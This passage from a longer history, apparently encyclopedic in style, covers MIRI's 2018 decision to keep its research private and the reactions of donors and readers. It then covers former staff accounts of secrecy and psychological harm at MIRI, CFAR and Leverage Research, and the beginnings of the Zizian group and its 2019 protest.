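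MIRI therefore tried retreats and rooms where everyone understood that nothing would get out, except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process". Participants reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions.

These reports are believable, but they are weak evidence for a policy covering most of an organisation's research. Soares gave no figures and described no comparison with open retreats, and the people reporting had wanted to try the arrangement. Retreats also differ from ordinary weeks in ways other than privacy. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) remarked on the unusually productive conversations at small research retreats, and attributed much of the energy to the retreats' novelty and short duration. Years of private work across the whole institute would have neither. Feeling able to think freely also does not show that the research will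 work.

The inhibition also came partly from MIRI itself. Soares wrote that MIRI encouraged researchers to treat many ideas close to alignment as possibly dangerous until someone had shown that they were harmless. Researchers who were less anxious about their own ideas might have thought just as freely in public. One researcher whom MIRI funded continued to publish the vast majority of her work, explaining that she did not pursue research she thought would increase the risk. Soares would probably have seen this as the kind of self-restriction he wanted to remove.

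He said he was only describing how he thought about the decision, not giving an argument that should persuade any rational person in his position.

### Costs and outside reactions

MIRI also published a list of the drawbacks it expected from the policy. Attracting and assessing new researchers would be harder. MIRI would do less to help researchers elsewhere, and would get fewer ideas and less criticism from them in return. Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved their support. Keeping secrets would also take effort and put a strain on people, as some former staff later described.

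MIRI expected the drawbacks of keeping its research private to be substantial. It planned to put extra effort into recruiting and was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, but it expected to bear the remaining drawbacks more or less in full. It had not adopted such a policy years earlier because it had needed publicity and money more. By 2018 it thought plenty of other people were drawing attention to the risks of AI.

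Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent organisation in the field to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the decision as an experiment that would at least show other researchers what happened. OpenAI's charter already said that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons. Three months after MIRI's announcement, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2.

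Several LessWrong readers had mixed feelings about the announcement when Bensinger (2018) shared it there in *On MIRI's new research directions*. Ben Pace thought the policy was sensible for an organisation that wanted only to make progress, but a very bad strategy for building up a field. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that three years of working alone had given him lasting confidence in his own judgement. But Grothendieck is famous because his work succeeded, and the donor who remembered the unpublished idea of 2010 pointed out that talented people have also spent years in isolation on work that turned out to be pointless.

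David Manheim said that people working on biosecurity had a similar problem. They could not talk publicly about how to prevent certain attacks, because this might give someone the idea of carrying them out. He agreed that having to separate what one thinks about from what one discusses has real disadvantages.

Other readers worried about how the policy would affect people outside MIRI. Donald Hobson thought many of the people who would eventually make the breakthroughs were still students, who prepared to join the field by reading MIRI's work. He suggested that MIRI post even rough notes once it was confident they were safe. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on how to limit an AI's effects on the world, understood MIRI's reasons but was frustrated that he might spend years rediscovering something MIRI already knew.

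John Maxwell described a NASA practice he had read about, in which three teams separately write software to the same specification and the spacecraft acts on the majority's answer. The teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. He thought independent groups working on AI safety might offer similar protection. Secrecy does keep groups independent, but NASA's method also depends on comparing the teams' answers, which nobody outside MIRI could do with its private research.

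Outside criticism had already been useful on at least one subject. In 2019 two academic philosophers published critiques of MIRI's functional decision theory. The donor thought the critiques mostly missed its point but showed convincingly that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood some of the academic work they attacked. MIRI replied that a leading philosophy journal had recently accepted a paper in favour of the theory. Both the criticism and the acceptance were possible only because MIRI had published its work on the theory.

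### Paying for research nobody could see

The same donor, who wrote a long comparison of AI safety organisations every year to help others decide where to give, found MIRI's new policy "very awkward to deal with". If donors supported only research they could read, they would be paying people to reveal dangerous ideas. But if they supported anyone who claimed to have valuable secrets, charlatans could take advantage of them. An organisation might publish nothing because its results were dangerous, because it had none, because its staff enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets, or because they were hiding wrongdoing.

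The donor considered several solutions. Donors could rely on the researchers' character, but they would need to know them extremely well, and the donor did not trust MIRI or most other organisations that much. Staff might leak evidence of misconduct while keeping the dangerous ideas secret, but nobody could count on it. The most practical suggestion was for a few large donors to read the private work and tell everyone else whether it was worth supporting. The donor knew of no such arrangement at MIRI, but acknowledged that one might exist in secret.

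In the 2018 comparison, the donor wrote the final decision in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first. The donor had given to MIRI for many years but could not "in good faith" do so again without knowing what the organization was doing. MIRI's large budget and reserves were further reasons to give elsewhere.

Some readers thought this too strict. The researcher who published most of her own work argued that donors could judge MIRI by what it did publish and count the hidden work as overhead, much as they might accept a charity's spending on management. The secrecy would not matter if the public results alone were worth the money. But MIRI itself warned in 2020 that its public work did not represent its research as a whole, so a donor who followed this advice would be basing the decision on a small and unrepresentative part.

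Another reader objected that outsiders had hardly checked MIRI's research even when it was public. Paul Christiano, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong had engaged with it, but Christiano and Dai mostly said they did not see how it would work, and few others paid attention. Someone replied that the favourable review of the logical induction paper was an important exception, and that it had helped persuade Open Philanthropy to increase its support in 2017. The review was possible only because MIRI had published the paper. Open Philanthropy had previously struggled to judge the technical quality of MIRI's work and had found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as enthusiastic as the reviewer. It remained sceptical of MIRI's approach after the review, but now thought the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

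Open Philanthropy made its next grant three months after MIRI announced the policy. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) states that it saw the arguments for and against the grant much as before, and that it set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee. The page mentions no review of MIRI's private research. An addition that November brought the grant to $2,652,500. Open Philanthropy used the same procedure for its 2020 grant, which MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced as the largest MIRI had received.

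MIRI had predicted that secrecy would make it harder to raise money, but its income did not collapse. Its budget was $2.1 million in 2017, according to a fundraising appeal published around the time of the new policy (MIRI, 2018). In 2020 it spent slightly more than $7.4 million, partly because it moved staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. It held no formal winter fundraiser that year. More than two-thirds of the roughly $6.4 million in support it listed came from Open Philanthropy, which in 2017 had aimed to cover only about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI could therefore manage without persuading many small donors, as long as one very large donor trusted it.

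Donors could not check every result that MIRI announced. In 2018 Soares said he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, the 2014 agenda's question of how an AI could trust its successor. He promised a paper soon, or "at least, eventually." A year later a sympathetic reader was still hoping that MIRI would write the result up, and MIRI did not include it among the highlights of its public work in 2020. Soares may well have solved the problem, but mathematicians outside MIRI had no proof to examine. Another paper that MIRI promised at the same time, about AI systems that acquire their own goals during training, appeared in 2019 and was well received.

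### The research that failed

Soares had written in 2018 that nobody involved expected the new research to die soon. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but said it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) stated more mildly that MIRI had made less progress than it expected and was scaling the work back.

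Soares was not sure why the project had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the subject might be too hard, or the theory behind it might have been flawed. He did not mention secrecy. He also said they had given up partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to new experiments. Many people there, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. The agent foundations work continued, and most of MIRI's other research also remained private by default.

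The failure does not show that the secrecy was a mistake. MIRI's small team was trying to replace the foundations of modern AI, and would probably have failed under any publication policy. If the subject was too hard, outside readers would not have made it easier. But if the theory had a flaw, an outsider might have found it sooner, and if the trouble was poor execution, MIRI might have recruited better people by showing them the work. Outsiders might also have ignored the research, as most had before 2018.

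MIRI had expected the policy to speed up its research considerably. Two years later, its leaders thought the work was going too slowly. This is weak evidence against the prediction, since the work might have gone even more slowly in public, and MIRI ran no comparison to test this. Clark had hoped other researchers would learn something from the experiment, but neither he nor they could see what had gone wrong, only that the project had ended.

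It is hard to say whether the secrecy prevented any harm. Companies went on to build much more powerful AI with gradient descent, which suggests that rapid progress did not require MIRI's ideas. Publishing them might still have sped up progress further or opened up another route. The failure of MIRI's research makes it less likely that MIRI was hiding something as important as probability theory, although a failed project can still produce a few useful ideas.

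Because MIRI kept the research private, other researchers could not learn from its failure. A later critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that nobody outside MIRI knew what it had tried or why it had not worked. Outsiders could either repeat its mistakes or take its word that a whole approach was hopeless. MIRI had wanted to keep the option of releasing its findings later, but it does not seem to have published a technical account of the abandoned project. It may have had good reasons at first, while some of its staff were still trying to rescue the work, but an account becomes less useful the longer MIRI waits.

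### The turn to policy and public argument

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. During 2023 it decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the change in a strategy statement early in 2024. He wrote that researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time to prevent human extinction. MIRI's main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more capable than humans. It would try to explain the danger to as many people as possible and continue some research.

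Bourgon said MIRI made the change because it had less hope that anybody would find a technical solution and because the public had listened to its warnings more willingly than it expected. After the release of ChatGPT, an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most-read page on *Time*'s website for a week. Bourgon attended a forum at the United States Senate where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking participants how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. Bourgon still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan seemed even less likely to do so.

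One dissenter at MIRI, whose objection appeared with the statement, thought that over the longer term the organization was better at research than at public persuasion. The dissenter wanted MIRI to do more technical work that could help regulators set safety standards, and expected more from convincing scientists and the heads of AI companies than from legislation in the next few years.

The new strategy removed part of the case for secrecy. In 2018 MIRI could say little about its research because it had decided to leave outreach to others. Now it wanted governments to stop one of the world's most valuable industries, largely because MIRI itself judged that alignment was too hard to solve in time. Officials could read the general arguments for that judgement, which Yudkowsky and Soares had published at length, but not the years of private research that had also contributed to it.

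MIRI's views about when AGI would arrive had also changed. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years. By Soares's reasoning in 2018, an earlier arrival makes publishing less dangerous, because there is less time for anyone to turn an abstract insight into a more powerful machine. Nine years is perhaps long enough for some ideas to spread, but much too short for most of the slow developments he had worried about.

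Bourgon promised that the research team would expand and communicate its results better. This was a change of emphasis from 2018, when Soares had told researchers to treat explanation as secondary. Bourgon did not say what would happen to the results MIRI already held, and MIRI does not seem to have formally withdrawn the nondisclosure policy since then.

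## Former staff on secrecy at MIRI, CFAR and Leverage Research, 2017–2025

When Soares announced MIRI's policy in 2018, he explained why its leaders wanted to keep research private but wrote little about what this was like for staff. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 until June 2017, described the experience in October 2021. She had left before the announcement, but some of the work was already secret by then. She had stayed quiet for years out of fear, and decided to publish after reading an essay by Zoe Curzi about Leverage Research, another organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area.

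### Zoe Curzi on Leverage Research

Geoff Anders led Leverage, a non-profit founded in 2011. Its staff at first lived and worked in shared houses, in Brooklyn and then in Oakland, and put much of their effort into a theory of psychology that they hoped would make people far more capable. They also helped organise early conferences on effective altruism. The original group broke up in 2019, and Anders kept the name for a project on how sciences develop in their early stages.

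In 2021, while Anders was seeking money for the new project, an anonymous writer published *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*. People who had been in Leverage's circles knew some basic facts about the old group that nobody had gathered in one public place. The writer, who had friends who had been involved, denied wanting to discredit them. Curzi's essay, which the EA Forum dates to 13 October, was much more personal, and one reader found it far more damning.

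Curzi wrote that Leverage's plan for saving the world depended on "highly moldable young people self-transforming into Elon Musks". A supervisor she trusted told her there was good reason to think Anders was the best philosopher who had ever lived, better than Kant. Trainers did intimate psychological work, called debugging, with people they lived with or whose funding they decided. Debugging mostly went down the hierarchy, so juniors exposed their minds to their superiors. Some members came to fear that other people had implanted harmful mental processes in them, which they compared to demons. Curzi said she needed years after leaving to trust her own judgement again.

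She also wrote that Anders had everyone who left sign an "unofficial NDA" (non-disclosure agreement) promising not to talk badly about Leverage. In a comment under *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a reader asked to see the wording. The reader would have minded much less if the agreement restricted praise as well as criticism, or if it protected certain details but allowed general criticism. A ban on criticism alone would mislead outsiders, who already hear too little of it because former employees have other reasons to keep quiet. Such a promise can work even if no court would enforce it, since someone whose friends and colleagues all belong to the same circle could lose a lot by breaking it.

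In the comments on *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, someone who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 backed up much of the essay. This visitor remembered working weeks of about 80 hours and a plan to take over the world by becoming people like Musk, but had not come across the exit agreement or any talk of demons. The visitor had written about Leverage anonymously for years and, after commenting more openly, was told by email that Anders had already guessed who wrote one of the anonymous posts. Another person recalled signing some kind of non-disclosure agreement before a first session as a client, probably to protect Leverage's methods.

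One person who had enjoyed a weekend workshop was glad that Leverage had existed, but disliked how little it had published. They thought its reputation suffered partly because it never got credit for the conferences and techniques it had given the wider community.

### Jessica Taylor on MIRI

After Curzi's essay appeared, a commenter suggested that established rationalist groups had norms that prevented the kind of problems seen at Leverage. Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, called this definitely false. She thought most of what people condemned at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019, though she declined to say which was worse. She also described what she had liked about MIRI, which she joined after turning down a better-paid job at Google. She did some of her best research there, including work on logical induction.

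By her account, the atmosphere changed early in 2017. At a conference at Asilomar in California, she heard that a prominent researcher was persuading people that AI would reach human level in 5 to 15 years. The leaders of MIRI and CFAR also began to expect it sooner. Many of her colleagues moved to secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She says that MIRI told its researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project would then have to admit it. They were to talk to Soares instead, who would put people with similar projects in touch.

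Taylor wanted to write a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive. People discouraged her, arguing that if rationalists had a real conversation about the date, AI would arrive sooner and therefore be more dangerous. In Bostrom's terms, they feared an attention hazard. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge the danger for themselves. Outsiders could rarely do that with anything MIRI withheld. The danger does not look large, because if a prominent researcher was already giving dates to everyone at Asilomar, the people best able to build AI would have learned very little from a junior colleague's blog post.

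Taylor says that executives also discouraged her from revealing things that had nothing to do with AI capabilities but would harm the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR, and that people kept discussions of possible corruption in effective altruist institutions off the internet because they would look bad. Nobody pressed her to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but she says MIRI had pressed members to sign one years earlier, during a legal dispute with Louie Helm, its former director of development. When the same few people warn an employee that one remark might hasten the end of the world and another might embarrass the organisation, the employee will find it hard to separate the two concerns. Taylor became very anxious about writing anything even slightly critical.

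In the autumn of 2017, some months after leaving MIRI, she had a psychotic episode and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She had taken psychedelics and then lost three nights of sleep. She believed that she had destroyed parts of the world and could harm people with her mind. She wrote that people had encouraged her for over a year to take seriously the possibility that a blog post could destroy the world, and suggested it was unsurprising that she came to believe something similar about her thoughts. She described this encouragement as one of several contributing causes.

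### The rule against asking

Some LessWrong readers thought the rule Taylor described made no sense. One argued that if MIRI wanted the people who understood the danger of AI to stay ahead of those who did not, it needed its researchers to be as productive as possible, which meant letting them talk to each other. Others replied that armies, intelligence services and computer security teams all restrict information to those who need it. They do this even with trustworthy staff, because anyone can reveal something by accident, and staff can leak only what they know. It may also be too late to start making rules once an organisation has discovered something dangerous.

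Taylor answered that the rule protected almost nothing. If ten researchers were free to ask about each other's work and three replied that they could not discuss it, the other seven would know who was doing secret research but would be no closer to building an AI. MIRI could have let people say that their project was secret. She inferred that the rule had some other purpose, such as controlling people by isolating them, though she thought this might have developed unintentionally as people copied each other.

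She seems to be right that the rule hid very little. Her conclusion about its purpose is much weaker, because organisations often make clumsy rules for innocent reasons. One commenter had the impression that many MIRI researchers liked to say nothing about their work because this saved them from working out exactly what they were allowed to say. Taylor replied that the rule had been compulsory.

If Taylor remembers the rule correctly, it is also hard to reconcile with Soares's later argument that privacy helped colleagues share ideas freely, because researchers who were not allowed to ask about each other's projects would get little of that benefit. But MIRI may have relaxed the rule after she left, or researchers may have talked freely within each project.

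The comparison with military secrecy also led to discussion of support for people who find secrets hard to bear. A commenter thought that armies and intelligence services probably employ therapists with whom staff can discuss secret work. Someone who had done classified work for an American company recalled that it expected employees to report any mental health problem to its security office. Employees believed that the office would tell the military, which might then withdraw their clearance, so they had a good reason to hide their problems. Taylor could think of only one occasion when MIRI's leaders had tried to help her cope with keeping secrets, when they referred her to Anna Salamon of CFAR for advice. She did not go, because she did not trust Salamon to put helping her above political loyalties.

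### Scott Alexander's comment and Michael Vassar's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular with rationalists, thought Taylor had left out the real explanation. In a comment under her post, he wrote that she had belonged to a group around Michael Vassar, MIRI's former president. According to Alexander, Vassar's friends regarded ordinary society as hopelessly corrupt and tried to "jailbreak" people from it with tough conversations and sometimes psychedelic drugs. He said they made people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR, saw the near-psychotic states that followed as a success, and discouraged those who became seriously ill from seeking treatment. He also said that most of the people in Taylor's account had been involved with either Vassar or a splinter group, some of whose members protested at a CFAR event in 2019.

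Alexander admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of this and that, as a psychiatrist, he was bound to be biased on the subject. He did not think Vassar meant any harm. He said Vassar had always been kind to him and that many people had worked with Vassar without such trouble. From what Taylor's post implied, Alexander also thought MIRI had been right to worry about her and to suggest ordinary medical help.

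Alexander then talked to Vassar, who disagreed with him, and added an update to the comment. They agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the rationalists' social network. They also agreed that Vassar had influenced some of the people there, although he may not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that others passed on. Vassar denied this and intended to explain more fully later. The update is much milder than the original comment, in which Alexander described Vassar as personally setting out to change people.

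There is another possible reason why Vassar knew several people who became ill. A commenter wrote in *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, a LessWrong discussion that December, that helping someone through a breakdown is hard and thankless, and that most people keep their distance for fear of being blamed if it goes wrong. Anyone who repeatedly tries to help will therefore appear in many such stories, whether or not he caused any of the breakdowns.

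Taylor saw an inconsistency in the reaction to her post. Readers had ridiculed Leverage for believing that people could plant harmful things in each other's minds, yet some of the same readers now believed Vassar could cause psychosis by talking to someone, or even by talking to someone who then talked to the patient. The case against Vassar is weak if people have little influence of this kind, but if they have a lot, Leverage was investigating something real, however badly it went about it. Alexander agreed that this was "very awkward". Another commenter suggested that perhaps one person in ten thousand has an unusual power to harm others this way, so it makes sense to worry only about that person. Taylor answered that one would then want to know how the power works, and that some people at Leverage might have it too.

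### The votes and Taylor's second post

Taylor's post had a score above +200 before Alexander commented on it. When she wrote her second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), in December, the first had fallen to +61 and his comment had reached +382. She took this to mean that readers thought he had discredited her. Yudkowsky and others said that leaving out Vassar was an oversight large enough to be misleading. The totals show that many readers valued Alexander's comment highly, but not which of Taylor's claims they rejected. They also don't show how many people voted, because a single vote can be worth more than one point.

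LessWrong's moderators thought that discussions like this one tended to go badly when readers had only one kind of vote. With Taylor's permission, they used her second post to test a system that let readers vote separately on a comment's overall value and on whether they agreed with it. Some readers thought a post about psychosis and suicide was the wrong place for an experiment.

In the second post, Taylor answered Alexander point by point. She wrote that before she talked extensively with Vassar, she had already taken psychedelics and felt that people around her were acting harmfully. Two other people who had experienced psychosis and knew Vassar well had said that he was not the main cause. One reported that he had encouraged her to take fewer drugs, and the other reported refusing some that he had recommended. In a message from October 2017, Vassar wrote about such breakdowns, "We really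 don't want this happening so frequently." Taylor's friends had tried to look after her at home for about a week and then, in contact with Vassar, decided that she needed a psychiatric hospital. She also said that at least two former MIRI employees who had not talked much with Vassar had become psychotic in recent years.

Some of Taylor's evidence was less favourable to Vassar. A third person had named a fixation on him as one of the triggers of an illness, though the two had spoken very little. Taylor also wrote that while she was ill, Vassar suggested a medication for her sleep that made her psychosis worse, though she thought it had been a reasonable guess. In a comment, she acknowledged a political motive for protecting Vassar, her friend, and said it had probably made her write more like a lawyer.

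Taylor's larger argument was about the idea of an information hazard itself. Her job at MIRI involved thinking about AI strategy, including unlikely futures in which an AI tortured enormous numbers of people. MIRI also kept some mathematics about extortion and binding commitments private, which she connected with Yudkowsky's reaction to Roko's post. She thought the main problem was being unable to discuss frightening ideas most of the time, rather than learning them in the first place. She wrote that even employees could not check whether the secrecy was necessary.

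The silence itself may have done some of the harm, as with the reader whom the ban on Roko's basilisk had upset. Silence may protect the public from a dangerous idea, but it leaves an employee who already knows the idea with nobody to talk to. Taylor felt calmer the more she could talk about her experience, and she had not seen this harm the people she told.

Taylor also accused people of using the word "infohazard" to cover up the circumstances of deaths in the wider community. One commenter called this almost entirely unsubstantiated. The commenter noted one possible exception, but said the splinter group would have done the concealing in that case, rather than the people at MIRI and CFAR whom Taylor criticised.

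### Replies from MIRI and CFAR

Soares felt uncomfortable contradicting a former employee in public, so he asked Taylor whether she would mind a critical reply. She had no objection. He wrote that many of her claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted", and that he had felt a barrier between them since she left MIRI. He was sorry about what she had gone through and still valued her research.

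Taylor and Soares disagreed most sharply about a conversation on how to build AGI. Taylor remembered Soares telling her that the necessary pieces were probably already available and that someone only had to put them together. She recalled that he would not explain how, because that would be dangerous, but encouraged her to work it out herself. She found this absurd and frightening, since it implied that MIRI knew how to build AGI and that she might soon know as well. Soares replied that he had not meant that the pieces probably already existed, and that he had not expected either of them to produce a working design. Other readers supposed that he had wanted a design that would fail in an instructive way. Taylor pointed out that such a design could not have shown that the pieces were available.

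Both accounts may be sincere. A manager might set such a task as an exercise and forget how it would sound to someone who already believed that MIRI had dangerous secrets. MIRI's reputation for secrecy made the alarming interpretation more believable, and the secrecy itself made it hard for Taylor to ask a colleague what Soares had meant.

Some of the other corrections were about emphasis. Taylor had written that MIRI's leaders thought it hopeless to persuade researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to stop dangerous work. Soares said his point was that persuading them might take too long. She had also heard that he complained about Vassar distracting "his" employees, but he said he meant someone else. Taylor also reports that in 2021 Soares admitted that he had posted "political banalities" on MIRI's blog while she worked there.

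Taylor had also described a conversation with Salamon about Vassar's criticism of the leaders. Salamon was unhappy that Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". As Taylor understood it, Salamon feared that people would lose motivation if they no longer agreed on who their leader was. Salamon said years later that she had worried about bias, because Vassar encouraged people only to lower their opinion of Yudkowsky. Taylor added this explanation to her post, but said it did not match her impression at the time.

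Salamon conceded more about CFAR than Taylor had alleged. Taylor had written that debugging at CFAR followed the hierarchy, much as it did at Leverage, and that Salamon did a lot of it. Salamon wrote that she had not said things she believed to be false, but had chosen what to say more manipulatively than she let on. "I hoarded information to have more control of people," she wrote, and to stop them from affecting CFAR's plans in ways she could not predict. She thought others went along with this partly because it was easier and partly because the work made them all feel important. Her admission is the strongest evidence in the dispute that one of these organisations withheld information for reasons other than danger, because she ran CFAR.

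Duncan Sabien, who then worked for MIRI in a non-technical job and had not overlapped with Taylor, thought that her second post left readers with strong impressions that its evidence did not support, and that she presented her interpretations of other people's words as the words themselves. After she had, in his view, misdescribed his comments twice in a row, he put the chance that any summary of hers was wrong at more than 50 per cent. He suggested that she write "said things which I interpreted to mean" instead of "said". Another commenter agreed that the posts looked like a veiled attack, perhaps an unconscious one, but noticed that Taylor answered criticism as though she wanted to find out the truth. She corrected several statements, including a factual error that she had made by filling in a gap from memory.

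### Leverage and MIRI compared

Several people who knew both organisations rejected Taylor's comparison. The 2014 visitor rated Leverage about 9 out of 10 for how far it could distort a person's view of reality, and rated MIRI, CFAR, FHI and several start-ups no higher than about 7. Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, said that secrecy and fear of leaks had been drastically worse at Leverage than anywhere else he had seen in the community. He had never heard of MIRI or CFAR separating people from their friends because they might carry harmful mental objects, as Leverage had reportedly done near the end.

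Habryka had bad experiences with Leverage between 2015 and 2017 but never wrote them up. He said that both Leverage and the Centre for Effective Altruism had used non-disclosure agreements and legal threats against people around him, and that he was afraid of getting those people into trouble. He apologised for accusing Leverage of deception without giving examples, and advised readers not to accept such accusations until someone offered specific evidence. He agreed with Taylor on one point, that some of MIRI's leaders had underestimated the drawbacks of its secrecy.

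### Which claims hold up

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Leverage hoped to save the world by transforming its own staff | Agreed. Curzi and the 2014 visitor describe the same plan |
| Several people in one part of the community became psychotic around 2017 | Agreed by Taylor, Alexander and Vassar |
| CFAR's leadership withheld information to keep control | Agreed. Salamon admitted it |
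| MIRI forbade researchers to ask about each other's work | Disputed. Taylor remembers hearing a policy announced from above at a meeting, apparently this one, but conceded that not everyone remembers it |
| Soares told Taylor that the pieces for AGI probably existed | Disputed. He says he did not mean that it was likely |
| Vassar's circle caused most of the breakdowns | Disputed. Vassar denies it, and Alexander softened the claim |
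| MIRI's rules helped to cause Taylor's illness | Unverifiable. Drugs, lost sleep, frightening ideas and conflict at work all came together |
| MIRI's hidden research was dangerous enough to justify the rules | Unverifiable from outside, because the research is still private |

Nobody can establish the cause of one person's illness from blog posts. Taylor knows her own history better than any commenter, and the content of her delusions closely followed what she says she heard at work. That explains the form her fears took but does not show that she would have stayed well in another job. She said herself that she had no reason to think Google or a university would have been better for her. Alexander's alternative explanation has the same weakness, since he also inferred a cause from whom people spent time with.

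### Inquiries and later reassessments

Leverage's former head of operations published her own long account in December 2021, defending the attempt to do hard things. Leverage also investigated the old group and reported on the inquiry in 2022. An organisation can learn a good deal about itself from such an inquiry, but only if people confide in the institution they are complaining about. An outside investigator would have had a better chance of hearing from anyone who still felt bound by the exit agreement.

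CFAR also reviewed its past, mostly in person. It had published one statement about its failure to notice a man's abusive behaviour in time. Critics alleged that its leaders had knowingly tolerated such behaviour by people in the community. Sabien, a former employee, replied that CFAR had acted as soon as it knew and had openly admitted serious failures. Salamon wrote in 2021 that she had made "stupid and harmful errors" and should have understood sooner, but had never meant to tolerate serious harm. CFAR held a weekend meeting to discuss what had gone wrong in the organisation as a whole. In 2025, one attendee could not recall anyone writing it up for the public.

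In July 2025, Benjamin Hoffman, a friend of Taylor's, published *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?*, which objected to LessWrong's plan to ban a persistent critic. Hoffman thought the site had worse problems. In 2022 Yudkowsky had published "Death with Dignity", a serious post despite its April Fools' Day date, which assumed that humanity would probably not survive AI. Hoffman argued that this admission and the rise of OpenAI should have made the community stop and ask what it had done wrong, including the "culture of silencing" that Taylor had described. He also said that MIRI had largely stopped publishing after she left. The timing is roughly right, but MIRI was changing its research programme in the same year, so her departure may have had little to do with it.

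Hoffman had not been invited to CFAR's weekend. He said an attendee told him this was because he was "not a STEM person", although he has a master's degree in mathematics and statistics. Another attendee guessed it was because he had never worked at CFAR, and thought all but one of the attendees had. Hoffman replied that he knew of other exceptions. In any case, he gave no credit for private discussions that led to no visible improvement.

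Others thought Hoffman was ignoring what had changed. One commenter said that MIRI had become far more willing to criticise AI companies and effective altruists since 2022. Hoffman answered that this was not enough unless MIRI also worked out why it had once thought it wise to be so agreeable. Habryka said he had spent hundreds of hours, perhaps more than a thousand, examining the community's failures or calling on others to do so, and complained that Hoffman had not engaged with any of it. Another user was considering a public review of the previous ten years. This user thought CFAR was a fairer subject than MIRI, because MIRI had been working on a hard scientific problem against a deadline set by other people, while CFAR could have taken as long as it liked.

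## The 2019 protest against MIRI and CFAR and later criminal cases

The splinter group that Scott Alexander mentioned in his comment on Taylor's post formed around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who moved to the Bay Area to join the rationalists. In November 2019 she and three associates protested at a CFAR event, and police arrested all four. Since 2022 six people have died in violence that investigators link to people around her. LaSota is not charged with causing any of the deaths, and news reports up to mid-November 2026 record no convictions for them.

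Outsiders call the group the Zizians. LaSota rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to a filing by her lawyers quoted in the Associated Press's *Competency review ordered for leader of cultlike Zizians group* (2026). The others also do not use the name or agree that they have a leader. The label is convenient, but it can make a loose set of friends look like an organisation whose members are all responsible for one another's actions.

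### From CFAR events to a tugboat

LaSota graduated in computer engineering in Alaska in 2013. She was a keen reader of LessWrong and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, and hoped to find work among people who took those ideas seriously. Housing in the Bay Area was expensive, so she and some other effective altruists lived on sailboats in the Berkeley Marina. In 2017 she began recruiting people for a "Rationalist Fleet". They sailed a Second World War tugboat down from Alaska, but struggled to maintain it and eventually abandoned it. Some of them then moved into trailers and converted box trucks in Vallejo, on land owned by Curtis Lind, who had kept a boat in the same harbour.

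LaSota also went to CFAR's events. LaSota's beliefs and behaviour at some of them worried Anna Salamon, who tried to keep her out of a fellowship programme, but a committee overruled Salamon. After more staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota.

LaSota and her friends came to regard MIRI and CFAR as corrupt. They said the two organisations discriminated against trans women, had used donors' money to pay for the silence of a former staff member who accused MIRI's leaders of serious misconduct, and ignored animals in their plans for Friendly AI. Most of the group were transgender or non-binary, and they considered eating meat a grave wrong, so the complaints about trans women and animals mattered to them personally. CFAR's staff would say they excluded LaSota because of her behaviour, but she could see the exclusion as a corrupt institution's retaliation against a critic.

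### Borrowed ideas and new ones

The group adopted timeless decision theory from the wider community, along with the advice to ignore blackmail so as not to invite it. It also adopted "heroic responsibility" from the Harry Potter novel. Someone with heroic responsibility must make sure that a problem gets solved, and reporting it to the authorities is not enough.

LaSota's circle took the decision theory to require resolute opposition to anything they thought wrong, including many ordinary social norms. The theory supports this much less than it might seem to. A landlord who sues for unpaid rent does not choose his tenants by how easily they give in, and a police officer will usually arrest a person who refuses to be arrested. If the other side will go ahead regardless, refusing prevents nothing and the refuser suffers the penalty. The theory also justifies only withholding what the blackmailer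 wants, so attacking him would need a separate justification. Nobody had satisfactorily defined a threat, so people who felt persecuted could call almost any demand a threat.

Other ideas were the group's own. LaSota held that the two hemispheres of a person's brain could have different values and genders, and that one might be good and the other evil. Members tried to let one hemisphere sleep at a time, which in practice meant going without sleep, and believed this would strengthen their commitment. An anonymous rationalist blamed the practice for a member's death in 2018. LaSota replied on her blog that the member had not done it correctly, a defense that could be used to dismiss any bad result.

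### The protest

CFAR was holding its event at a retreat in Occidental, a small town in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco. LaSota and Emma Borhanian wore robes and masks, and the protesters handed out pamphlets criticising MIRI and CFAR. Some attendees felt threatened. A group of children was staying at the same site for an unrelated event.

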